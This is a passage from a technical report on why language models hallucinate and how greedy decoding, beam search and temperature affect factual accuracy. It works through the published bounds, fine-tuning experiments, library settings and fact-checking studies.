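Kalai and colleagues also derive the earlier result about facts seen once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. The correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is close to 20% only for very large training sets.

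The case of weak models matters most for small ones. Some models can't judge validity well however long they train, because no setting of their parameters fits the data. If even the best setting misjudges 15% of the test statements, the error rate is at least 30%, minus the two small terms. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which sees only the last two words. It has to complete these two sentences with "her mind" or "his mind":

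- She lost it and was completely out of…
- He lost it and was completely out of…

Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for both and is wrong at least half the time on average. A small transformer sees much more of the text, but it may not have the capacity to store two obscure people's details separately, which would have a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues don't calculate the size of this effect.

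### Whether this applies to greedy decoding

These proofs concern text drawn at random from a model's distribution. Greedy decoding in effect gives a single text a probability of 1, so without a prompt, the model would produce the same text every time. If that text were true, the model's hallucination rate would be zero, no matter how many facts appeared only once in its training data.

With prompts, the inequality still holds but gives a very weak bound. Suppose greedy decoding gives a date for every birthday question and gets 60% right, so its error rate is 40%. Twice the judge's error is also about 40%, because the judge rejects every correct date that greedy decoding failed to choose. But δ is 40% as well, since greedy decoding gives all its probability to answers that match real text only 60% of the time. Subtracting δ leaves a lower bound of about zero on the error rate.

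Greedy decoding still makes errors. If a prompt asks for a birthday the model did not see in training and the model always answers, the most probable date has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In the trigram example, greedy decoding completes both sentences with "her mind" or both with "his mind", so it gets one of them wrong.

When the model has partial information, greedy decoding should do better than a random draw from its distribution. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, with 0.10 on one year and 0.05 on each of eighteen others. Greedy decoding is then right 10% of the time and a random draw 5.5% of the time (0.10² + 18 × 0.05²), so both are wrong in at least 90% of cases.

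Miao and Kearns provide indirect evidence that concentrating probability can reduce false statements. They fine-tuned T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, on invented biographies, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last stage of training. This made the model overconfident, and false statements in its free generation fell by about 40%. But the same late repetition increased hallucination in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which have 354 million and 774 million parameters. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced hallucination in those models by 8% to 10%. Greedy decoding concentrates probability during generation without changing the model's parameters, so these results don't show how it would affect a particular model.

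### Why base models seldom write "I don't know"

A model could avoid all these errors by generating a statement that it lacks the fact. Base models seldom do this because their training text rarely contains such a statement where the fact would go. An author who doesn't know where someone was born usually leaves the birthplace out, rather than writing "She was born in" and then adding that they have no idea where. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about retractions such as "actually never mind, I have no idea".

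The probability of a phrase such as "I don't know" depends on how often writers used it in similar places, and very little on what the model has stored. A base model may well write it in a dialogue between two teenagers, where it is common, even if the model has stored the answer.

A model could also give a vague but true completion, such as "She was born in a small town". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries at least some information about whether a subject is familiar. This information had little effect on the text, and the models preferred specific completions for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

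### What instruction tuning changes

Developers can't easily fix the problem by adding the missing facts after the main training. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that when a 44-million-parameter model was trained further on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in reduced how much the model forgot in the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

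Fine-tuning can change how a model answers when it lacks a fact. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on questions and answers. They argue that when a training question is beyond the model's knowledge, the model can't learn the link between question and answer, but it can still learn what answers to such questions look like, and it then gives the same sort of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

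In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. In another, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions and compared three sets of training answers:

| Training answers | Result on unfamiliar questions |
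|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar ones |

The top row shows a risk of tuning a small model on detailed answers written by people or by larger models. Even if every answer is correct, many will contain facts that the small model has not stored, so it learns to give that much detail whether or not it has the facts. This may be one reason Ivgi and colleagues found more hallucination in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

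Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers, can make the model more likely to guess or more likely to answer "I don't know". Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could never score worse. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model increasingly gave that response. With that scoring, an attempted answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if its chance of being right is above 60%.

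Most benchmarks encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating in the prompt how confident a model must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is 90%, for example, a wrong answer would lose 9 points and a correct one would gain 1.

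A tuned model can still give a false answer when told to decline if it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Tuning can also make the probabilities less informative. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, but its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Among years that a model assigns a probability of 0.10, the share that are correct may therefore be closer to 10% for a base model than for the tuned model made from it.

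## How greedy decoding, beam search and temperature choose the words

When a model gives the most likely year a probability of 0.10, greedy decoding always outputs that year, and random sampling outputs it about one time in ten. Beam search may choose a sentence that leaves the year out and states a different fact.

Transformers, published by the company Hugging Face, is a widely used library for running language models. Its version 5 reference manual, *Generation*, includes an example in which GPT-2 small continues "Today is" under greedy decoding. The model adds "the day when we can", with probabilities of 0.24, 0.07, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.08 for the five tokens. The phrase reads smoothly, but its joint probability is only about 0.00003.

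### What temperature does to one distribution

Temperature divides every token's score by a number T before the softmax. If z_v is the score of token v and p(v) is its ordinary probability, the new probability is:

P_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

The second form is easier to work with by hand. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, and a temperature of 0.1 raises each one to the tenth power. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results then makes them add up to 1. The ranking of the tokens never changes, and as Aboulalaâ points out, even the least likely token keeps a probability above zero.

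Take the earlier example of a model that gives one year a probability of 0.10 and 18 other years 0.05 each. Temperature changes these probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | Likeliest year | Each other year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.1, random sampling picks the most likely year 98% of the time, but that year is no more likely to be correct. If the original probabilities were accurate, that year is still wrong nine times in ten. Someone who ran the model ten times at this temperature would have an 84% chance of seeing the same year every time, and might wrongly take this as a sign that the model had stored the fact.

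The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero. Programs that accept a temperature of zero usually use greedy decoding instead.

### Beam search step by step

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the usual algorithm for machine translation. It works the same way for continuing a text:

1. **Start** with the prompt and a score of zero.
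2. **Expand** each partial text by adding every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, which gives a long list of candidates.
3. **Score** each candidate by adding the logarithm of the new token's probability to the running total.
4. **Prune** the list to the k candidates with the highest totals, where k is the beam width. A text that has reached its end-of-text token stays on the list with its total unchanged.
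5. **Finish** when the candidate with the highest total is a complete text, and return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With a beam width of 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, beam search compares about 320,000 candidates in a typical step. It ranks them by adding the logarithms of their token probabilities, which gives the same order as multiplying the probabilities and avoids products too small for a computer to represent.

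Beam search can stop once a finished text is more probable than every unfinished text in the beam. None of the unfinished texts can overtake it, because each further token has a probability below 1 and so lowers a text's total probability. But the search can still miss the most probable text, because it may have pruned that text's opening several steps earlier.

Since every token lowers the total, the plain score favours short texts. Length normalisation counteracts this by dividing the total by a power of the text's length L:

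score = log P(text) / L^α

When α is 0, this is the total log probability. When α is 1, it is the average log probability per token, which ranks texts by their geometric mean token probability. In the earlier railway example, that mean was 0.72 for the ten-token sentence and 0.84 for a 30-token one with an equally uncertain year. With α at 1, beam search would therefore choose the longer sentence, although its joint probability is 0.005, compared with 0.039 for the shorter one.

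In Transformers, the exponent α is confusingly named `length_penalty`, even though positive values favour longer texts. Normalisation also makes the simple stopping rule unsafe, because adding predictable words can raise an unfinished text's average. Hugging Face therefore offers three stopping rules: stop when there are as many complete texts as beams, when a rough test indicates that a better text is unlikely, or only when no better text is possible.

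### An example with a beam width of 2

Suppose a model has to continue "The bridge was". It gives "built" a probability of 0.40, "designed" 0.35, and 25 other words 0.01 each. To keep the example short, "in 1887" and "by Telford" are single tokens, and the text ends after them. After "built", the model gives "in 1887" a probability of 0.10 and 18 other dates 0.05 each. After "designed", it gives "by Telford" 0.30 and 14 other names 0.05 each.

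Greedy decoding takes "built" and then "in 1887". Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both "built" and "designed" after the first step, then compares their continuations:

| Continuation | Joint probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| designed by Telford | 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 | −2.25 |
| built in 1887 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 | −3.22 |
| built in another year | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 each | −3.91 |
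| designed by someone else | 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 each | −4.05 |

Beam search returns "The bridge was designed by Telford". A wider beam would return the same text, since no text that starts with one of the 25 other words can have a joint probability above 0.01.

The model gives a higher total probability to naming a date (0.40) than to naming a designer (0.35). Beam search still names the designer, because the model spreads its probability over many dates but concentrates it on one designer's name. Beam search favours openings after which the model gives a high probability to a few words, whether or not those words are true.

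That could make the text more or less accurate. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the sentence about Telford is right 30% of the time and the one about 1887 only 10%, so beam search has avoided the weaker guess. But the 0.30 may just reflect how often Telford's name follows "designed by" in the training text, in which case beam search has replaced an uncertain date with a default answer. Determining which effect is larger requires experiments that check the output, which the next section covers.

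### The same example at a low temperature

Now suppose the program applies a temperature of 0.1 at each step, before the beam adds up its scores. The tenth powers of 0.40 and 0.35 differ by a factor of 3.8, so "built" gets 0.792 and "designed" 0.208. After "built", "in 1887" now has a probability of 0.983. After "designed", "by Telford" has a probability of almost exactly 1. The joint probabilities are:

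- **built in 1887:** 0.792 × 0.983 ≈ 0.78
- **designed by Telford:** 0.208 × 1.000 ≈ 0.21

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes the date win. At 1, the date lost because the most likely year had a probability of only one tenth after "built". At 0.1, the most likely continuation of each opening gets nearly all the probability, so "built" wins because it is more likely at the first step.

The change isn't gradual in one direction, as the joint probabilities at other temperatures show:

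| Temperature | built in 1887 | designed by Telford | Beam search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.105 | the name |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.309 | the name |
| 0.2 | 0.423 | 0.338 | the date |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 0.208 | the date |

At a temperature of 0.5, the name is slightly further ahead in relative terms than at 1. The order changes at about 0.22.

### Why beam search becomes greedy as temperature approaches zero

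The switch to the greedy text happens in general, if the temperature is low enough. Let v* be the most probable token at some step and v any other token. From the temperature formula:

P_T(v) / P_T(v*) = (p(v) / p(v*))^(1/T)

The fraction in brackets is below 1, so its power approaches zero as T does. The vocabulary is finite, so the probability of v* approaches 1. Greedy decoding picks such a token at every step. The joint probability of the greedy text is therefore a product of a fixed number of factors that each approach 1, so it also approaches 1.

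If the greedy text has a joint probability above one half, beam search returns it at any width. All other complete texts together have a probability below one half, so none of them can be more probable. Beam search also can't prune the greedy text before it is complete, because each opening of that text is at least as probable as the whole, which leaves less than one half for all the other candidates in the beam.

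The argument assumes that no two tokens tie for the highest probability at any step of the greedy text, and that texts have a maximum length. It also holds with length normalisation, because the greedy text's total log probability approaches zero as the temperature falls, while every other text's total falls without limit. Dividing each total by a power of the text's length can't reverse that order when length is limited.

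A temperature of 0.1 may still be too high for beam search to match greedy decoding. Suppose that in the bridge example, after "built", the model gives "in 1887" a probability of 0.10 and ten other dates 0.09 each. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "in 1887" is only 0.22, and the joint probability of "built in 1887" is 0.18. Beam search still returns the sentence about Telford, which has a probability of 0.21. Near-ties like this are likely when a model has not stored a date, so low-temperature beam search can differ from greedy decoding on the details that the model lacks.

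### What "low-temperature beam search" can mean

In a paper, "beam search with a width of 2 at a temperature of 0.1" could mean any of three procedures, which don't all produce the same sentence in the bridge example.

| Procedure | Effect of the temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic search on rescaled probabilities | Changes the totals that the beam compares | The date |
| Random draws inside the beam | Changes each candidate's chance of staying in the beam | Nearly always the date or nearly always the name, depending on how the program adds up scores |
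| Ordinary beam search in software that ignores temperature when sampling is off | None | The name |

In Transformers, the decoding method depends on `num_beams`, which sets the beam width, and `do_sample`, which turns random sampling on or off. With one beam, the library uses greedy decoding when sampling is off and random sampling when it is on. With several beams, it uses ordinary beam search when sampling is off and what Hugging Face calls "beam-search multinomial sampling" when it is on. In the latter, random draws help decide which candidates are kept.

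Temperature has no effect in the Transformers library unless sampling is on. A researcher who sets `num_beams=2` and `temperature=0.1` but leaves sampling off therefore gets ordinary beam search at a temperature of 1. The user who posted *Greedy sampling with the new branch* on Hugging Face's forum had turned sampling off and set the temperature to 0, which from version 4.39 produced a warning to turn sampling on or unset the temperature. The library also would not save a model's settings file that specified a temperature with sampling off, so dacorvo, a Hugging Face employee, corrected the file in *Fix invalid generation config*.

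With sampling on, the result also depends on whether the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after applying the temperature. If it does, the date has a score of 0.78 in the bridge example and almost always wins. If the program instead divides the log probabilities by 0.1 and adds them up without rescaling, every total is ten times its ordinary value, so the ranking is the same as at a temperature of 1. If it then draws candidates in proportion to the exponentials of these totals, the name is about 15,500 times as likely as the date to be drawn first. Without rescaling, lowering the temperature towards zero leads to ordinary beam search, not to greedy decoding.

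In Transformers, the `renormalize_logits` setting applies this correction, but it is off by default. Hugging Face strongly recommends turning it on, because the search methods are designed for normalised scores and some adjustments leave them unnormalised. The setting also matters for custom code that adds a temperature to deterministic beam search. If the code divides log probabilities by the temperature without renormalising them, the temperature can't change which text the search selects.

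Other libraries use similar names for different behaviour. In Ai2's OLMo-core library, sampling is on by default but the default temperature is 0, so the default output is greedy, according to *Source code for olmo_core.generate.generation_module.config*. In LM-Polygraph, a library for estimating how uncertain a model's answers are, the number of beams has no effect unless sampling is on, according to *lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters module*. By that description, a user who asks for five beams but leaves sampling off should get greedy decoding.

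Even greedy decoding can produce different text in different programs. In *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, a vLLM user reports running the same model at the same numerical precision in Transformers and vLLM and getting different texts. The post doesn't establish the cause, but small rounding differences are a plausible one. If the model gives two candidate dates, such as 1912 and 1913, nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may then change too.

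Papers that compare decoding methods should therefore report:

- the library and its version
- whether random draws were on, and how many texts the researchers generated for each prompt
- the beam width
- the temperature, and whether the beam compared rescaled and renormalised probabilities
- any limit on which tokens the program could draw, including default limits
- the length exponent, the minimum and maximum length, and the stopping rule
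- any rule that blocked repeated phrases

In the Transformers library, random sampling draws only from the 50 most probable tokens unless the user or the model's settings file specifies otherwise. This default is easy to overlook. Even if a paper calls it "pure sampling", it differs from drawing from the whole vocabulary.

### The most probable text may be empty

Beam search only approximates a search for the most probable text. To see whether an exact search would do better, Stahlberg and Byrne ran one on 2,169 English sentences that a neural network had to translate into German. Their search explores one partial translation at a time and abandons it as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This can't miss the most probable translation, because adding words can only lower the probability.

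The quality measure is BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with that of a human one. Higher is better.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Most probable text missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search produced good translations partly because they failed to find the empty one. A stronger model's most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

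Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, also ran exact searches on language models. One was GPT-2 medium, which Yoshida lists at 345 million parameters, fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The others were LLaMA, a base model, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of it. These three had 7 billion parameters each and responded to instructions.

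| Model | Number of prompts | Most probable text was empty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned on stories | 1,571 | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 | 70.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 1,000 | 16.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 1,000 | 7.7% |

The models rarely produce an empty text when sampling at random. Its average probability was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA and about 4 or 5 in 10,000 for the story model. The empty text is still the most likely single output because there are so many good answers that each one is even less likely. If 10,000 good answers split the remaining probability evenly, each has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

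Stahlberg and Byrne treat empty translations as a serious fault in the model, but Yoshida argues that a model that perfectly matched its training data could also produce them. In the German–English portion of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems, about 0.39% of the German texts have an empty English counterpart. If an accurate model gives an empty translation that probability, the empty translation becomes the most probable output for any sentence with more than about 256 equally likely good translations, and long sentences easily have that many.

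Yoshida's explanation does not account for every case. The story collection is much cleaner, and Yoshida accepts that the empty endings there are the model's error. But under either explanation, a more thorough search can produce a worse text.

The most probable output is less likely to be empty when one answer dominates. Alpaca's most probable output was 151 tokens from the preamble when it was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, but was empty when it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty were short factual questions with a single answer.

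A method that favours short texts can reduce the number of errors in each output by leaving out facts, without making the remaining statements more reliable. An empty text contains no false statements, and a very short one contains few. In one of Yoshida's examples, a model translated a Chinese headline about bombings at Thai tourist sites that killed four people. The empty translation was about five times as probable as the best 12-token one, which mentioned the bombing, the tourist zone and the deaths. The best four-token translation was "Four people died".

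### Other weaknesses of the most probable text

Forcing the search to produce a longer text prevents empty outputs, but the result may still be unsuitable. When Yoshida blocked empty outputs from LLaMA, 17.2% of the most probable texts were a fragment of typesetting code, `\end{code}`. But the story model's best endings of a fixed length were grammatical and fitted the story.

The most probable text can also be unusually bland. Yoshida gives the example of a four-word sentence where each position has one common word with a probability of 0.10 and 90 rare words with a probability of 0.01 each. About 66% of randomly drawn sentences contain four rare words. But the most probable sentence consists of the four common words, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

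The same calculation applies to a biography of someone the model has stored no facts about. Suppose the biography needs four independent details, and the default answer for each, which is the most probable one, has a probability of 0.10. The most probable biography then uses all four defaults. If these probabilities are accurate, each default is a better guess than any alternative, but the chance that all four are right is only 1 in 10,000.

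Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* gives an example of beam search in which GPT-2 medium, with a beam width of 5, continues "It is astonishing how one can" with a remark about having a profound impact on many people's lives. The output then quotes an unnamed man who is "very proud of the work" he has done. The text is bland, with no name, date or place to check, and the quotation has no source. This is one example chosen for a manual, so it doesn't show how often beam search invents quotations.

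Choosing high-probability text can also help avoid errors. Yoshida describes a collection of text in which each sentence has a small, independent chance of containing a typo. A long text drawn at random would usually contain some typos, while the most probable text would contain none. The most probable text should also avoid some factual errors, but only when the correct answer is the most common one in the training text.

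### Wide beams in machine translation

Researchers have studied the effect of beam width most closely in translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* and the 2019 survey *Neural Machine Translation* report that very wide beams reduce translation quality because the outputs become too short. In the survey's English–German test, BLEU was highest at a width of 10.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ending the translation immediately has a probability of 0.0001, and more than ten other first tokens are more probable. A beam with a width of 10 prunes the empty translation at the first step, but one with a width of 1,000 may keep it. The empty translation's probability then stays the same, while every other candidate loses probability with each new token. A 30-token translation with an average token probability of 0.7 ends up at about 0.00002, so the search returns the empty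 translation instead.

Stahlberg and Byrne found that widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower but only reduced the share of sentences for which it missed the most probable translation from 57.7% to 53.6%. Length normalisation largely solved the length problem. On a subset of the sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, but beam search with a width of 10 and no normalisation still scored higher, at 37.0.

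*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence under an English–German model. The empty translation came first and the best translation tenth. Most of the others began much like the human translation, which suggests that the model could produce suitable wording but, besides favouring short outputs, ranked complete translations badly. One example can't show how often the best translation ranks this low.

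Wide beams can also magnify rare faults in the training data. Yoshida describes an experiment in which Ott and colleagues trained translation models on data where some of the "translations" were copies of the source sentence. When copies made up 1% of the data, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. When they made up 10%, scores more than halved for every decoding method tested except greedy search. The explanation is similar to that for empty translations, since a sentence has only one exact copy, while the remaining probability is spread over many good translations.

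These experiments measured translation quality, length and copying, but not hallucination. An empty translation omits facts and a copied source sentence leaves them untranslated, but neither invents a name or date. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a wider beam can make a text worse, but only indirect evidence about how many false statements it contains.

Beam search's tendency to favour short outputs may not affect base models that continue a text up to a fixed number of tokens. If all candidates have the same length, they can't score higher by ending early, and length normalisation doesn't change their ranking. A wide beam then favours predictable wording, which has a high total probability and often repeats earlier sentences.

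## Do greedy and beam decoding state more falsehoods than random sampling?

Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures all make a model's text more predictable. Researchers disagree about whether they also make it less accurate.

Lamba and colleagues list all three among the causes of hallucination. In their example, a model writing a biography calls a lawyer a doctor because "doctor" has the highest probability, then bases the rest of the biography on that mistake. They also argue that a low temperature strengthens whatever associations the model learned in training, including false ones. Their survey contains no experiment on this.

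The opposing view is that randomness adds errors. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) point out in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if a single token changes the year to 1962. A model that has stored the right year may still give the wrong one some probability. Random sampling will sometimes pick the wrong year, while greedy decoding won't as long as the right year is the most probable.

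The earlier example with 19 possible years supports this second view, since greedy decoding was right 10% of the time and a random draw 5.5%. The same holds for any single factual detail if the model's probabilities are accurate. Greedy decoding is then right with probability p_max, the probability of its top candidate. A random draw picks candidate i with probability pᵢ and is then right with probability pᵢ, so:

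chance that a random draw is right = Σ pᵢ² ≤ p_max × Σ pᵢ = p_max

On average, then, random sampling can't be more accurate than greedy decoding, though it can still be more accurate on a particular question. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, greedy decoding is wrong every time and sampling is right 30% of the time. Lamba and colleagues' doctor example is one such case. If such cases are common enough, the model's probabilities aren't accurate and the inequality no longer applies.

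The calculation also covers only one position in a text. Different decoding methods soon produce different sentences, which state different facts or none, so comparing the methods requires checking whole outputs.

### Checking sentences against Wikipedia

Massarelli and colleagues tested this in 2019 with their three models, which had 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was the title and first sentence of one of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. The models continued each prompt for 256 tokens, and an automatic checker judged the first five sentences. The researchers ran methods that involve random draws three times per prompt and averaged the results.

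The checker searches Wikipedia for relevant sentences and decides whether they support the generated sentence, refute it or leave the matter open. Massarelli and colleagues call a sentence verified if the checker either supports or refutes it. Their main measure of accuracy is:

supported share of verified = supported / (supported + refuted)

This measure excludes unverifiable sentences and counts a repeated sentence every time it appears. A second version treats sentences as duplicates if they have the same verdict based on the same evidence, and counts only the first. The table gives results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on news. The middle column is a share of all generated sentences, with duplicates counted once.

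| Text | Supported share of verified | Distinct supported sentences | Distinct four-token sequences per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 93.0% | 36.6% | 222 |
| Beam search, width 15 | 84.5% | 11.9% | 60 |
| Greedy | 78.7% | 12.1% | 67 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 70.8% | 11.4% | 137 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 70.2% | 11.1% | 144 |

Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Beam search has the highest share of supported sentences, but all four methods produce about the same number of distinct supported sentences, roughly 0.6 in every five.

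The checker was poor at finding false statements. Human annotators judged texts from 200 of the prompts, with five annotations for each. The checker identified 45.7% of the sentences they Judged supported and only 5.8% of those they judged refuted. Its labels were correct for 80.9% of the sentences it marked supported and 52.7% of those it marked refuted. Because it missed most of the false sentences, the supported shares in the table are much too high.

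The annotators' own results are therefore more informative:

| Method | Repeated sentences | Supported share of verified | Distinct supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.7% | 64.6% | 20.1% |
| Beam search, no repeated 20-token sequence | 31.6% | 56.9% | 19.7% |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0% | 50.2% | 23.3% |
| Greedy | 35.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 20.1% |

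Beam search keeps a large lead, but greedy decoding's lead over top-k sampling shrinks from more than 8 points to less than 1. With 200 prompts and annotators who often disagreed, a difference that small is no evidence that either method is more accurate.

The sampling settings help explain the near-tie. Massarelli and colleagues tried a range of values on the 124-million-parameter model and kept the ones that did best at producing supported sentences. For top-k sampling that was k = 2, so every draw was between the two most probable tokens. For top-p it was p = 0.4, so whenever the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.4, it is the only candidate and the method makes the same choice as greedy decoding. They report that higher values of k or p produced more refuted sentences. The experiment therefore compares greedy decoding with sampling that closely resembles it, and the gap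 would probably be wider at the more usual p = 0.9.

The human results also allow a rough estimate of how many different falsehoods each method produced, rough because the published shares are averages over prompts. Counting duplicates once barely changes the supported shares, which become 65.1% for beam search, 41.8% for greedy decoding and 41.2% for top-k sampling. Combining these with the last column of the table gives about 11 distinct false sentences per 100 generated for beam search, 25 for greedy decoding and 29 for top-k. Beam search produced about as many distinct true sentences as top-k, but fewer than half as many distinct false ones.

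### How much of beam search's lead is copying

Part of beam search's lead may come from copying. Each prompt contains a true sentence from Wikipedia, and beam search often repeats it, as it did with the opening about Princess Margaret. These copies count as supported, so if all five sentences are copies, the supported share is 100%, even after duplicates are removed.

Other measurements in the same study fit this explanation. Beam search with a width of 15 averaged only 2.1 distinct sentences per text with the 124-million-parameter model, compared with 4.6 for top-k sampling with k = 2. Its wording also overlapped far more with the Wikipedia page the prompt came from, scoring 569 on a standard overlap measure against 260. Massarelli and colleagues don't report results with copies of the prompt removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

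The main findings held across the three model sizes and several sets of training text, though the training text also affected the results. The 124-million-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia produced few distinct supported sentences under any decoding method, mainly because it tended to write endless lists of names like Wikipedia's own. For all the models, a smaller share of the generated sentences was supported when the prompts came from randomly chosen Wikipedia pages instead of famous subjects.

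### Names missing from the article

Lee and colleagues compared greedy decoding to nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, a more typical setting, on five base models trained on the same text. They used 16,000 opening sentences from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, half of them true and half false.

Their main measure looks at named entities, such as people, places and organisations. It is the share of named entities in the generated text that don't appear in the Wikipedia article on the prompt's subject:

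named-entity error = entities missing from the article / all entities in the text

The results for true prompts were:

| Parameters | Error, greedy | Error, top-p | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 45.2% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 19.4% | 0.1% |
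| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding had a lower error than nucleus sampling at every model size, by 12 to 15 percentage points. The 126-million-parameter model with greedy decoding also had a lower error than the 1.3-billion-parameter model with nucleus sampling, so on this measure changing the decoding method reduced error more than a tenfold increase in size did. But greedy decoding produced more repetition, and more than half of the smallest model's greedy output was repetitive by Lee and colleagues' measure, which detects passages that repeat at the end of a text.

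Named-entity error can differ from the rate of false claims. It counts a true sentence as an error if the sentence names someone the article doesn't mention, but it doesn't count a false sentence that links two names from the article. A text that keeps repeating its subject's name also scores well. Lee and colleagues compared the measure with human judgements of 200 texts. Its correlation with factual accuracy was −0.77 when one of the paper's authors judged the texts, but only −0.46 when the judgement was a majority vote of that author and two crowd workers.

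However, copying can't easily explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues also measured the share of generated texts that a Wikipedia sentence directly supported. With the false prompts, where repeating the opening shouldn't raise the score, the 126-million-parameter model scored 6.3% with greedy decoding and 0.8% with nucleus sampling. Both figures are very low, partly because a true statement doesn't count unless the retrieved sentences confirm it.

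One of their printed examples shows greedy decoding entrenching an error, as Lamba and colleagues describe. After the false prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", the 530-billion-parameter model wrote that cancer can be prevented by eating too much red meat, then too much sugar, then too much fat. With nucleus sampling, it dropped the pattern and linked liver cancer to alcohol use. But across all the false prompts, this model's named-entity error was lower with greedy decoding, at 28.0% compared with 40.5% for nucleus sampling.

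### The errors that remain without randomness

Lee and colleagues read through text that the 530-billion-parameter model generated with greedy decoding, and they describe two notable types of error that remain without random sampling.

In a named-entity mix-up, the model replaces a name with a similar one. For example, it wrote that the film *The Best of Me* was based on a novel by Gayle Forman. Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel, and Forman is an American author who writes similar books. In a fabricated fact, the model adds a detail with no evident source, such as "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister".

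Both types resemble the default answers that models give about unfamiliar subjects. A novelist's name has to follow "by", and if the model hasn't linked the film to Sparks, a writer of similar books is a likely choice. The examples come from a model far larger than the small ones in this report, which are missing more links of this kind.

### Random at the start, careful later

Newer models also repeat themselves when decoding favours probable text. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 2.2 million continuations with seven open models, ranging from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to a model with 11 billion. They scored diversity by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were unique within a text. Human text and sampling at a temperature of 1 both scored 93.3 out of 100, while beam search scored 12.8 at a width of 3 and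 6.2 at a width of 50. They didn't measure factual accuracy, but beam search's low diversity is why researchers have looked for methods that combine its accuracy with the variety of sampling.

Massarelli and colleagues tried delayed beam search, which produced the sentence about Margaret's second wedding. It draws the first token of each sentence at random, so sentences start differently and the text is less likely to loop.

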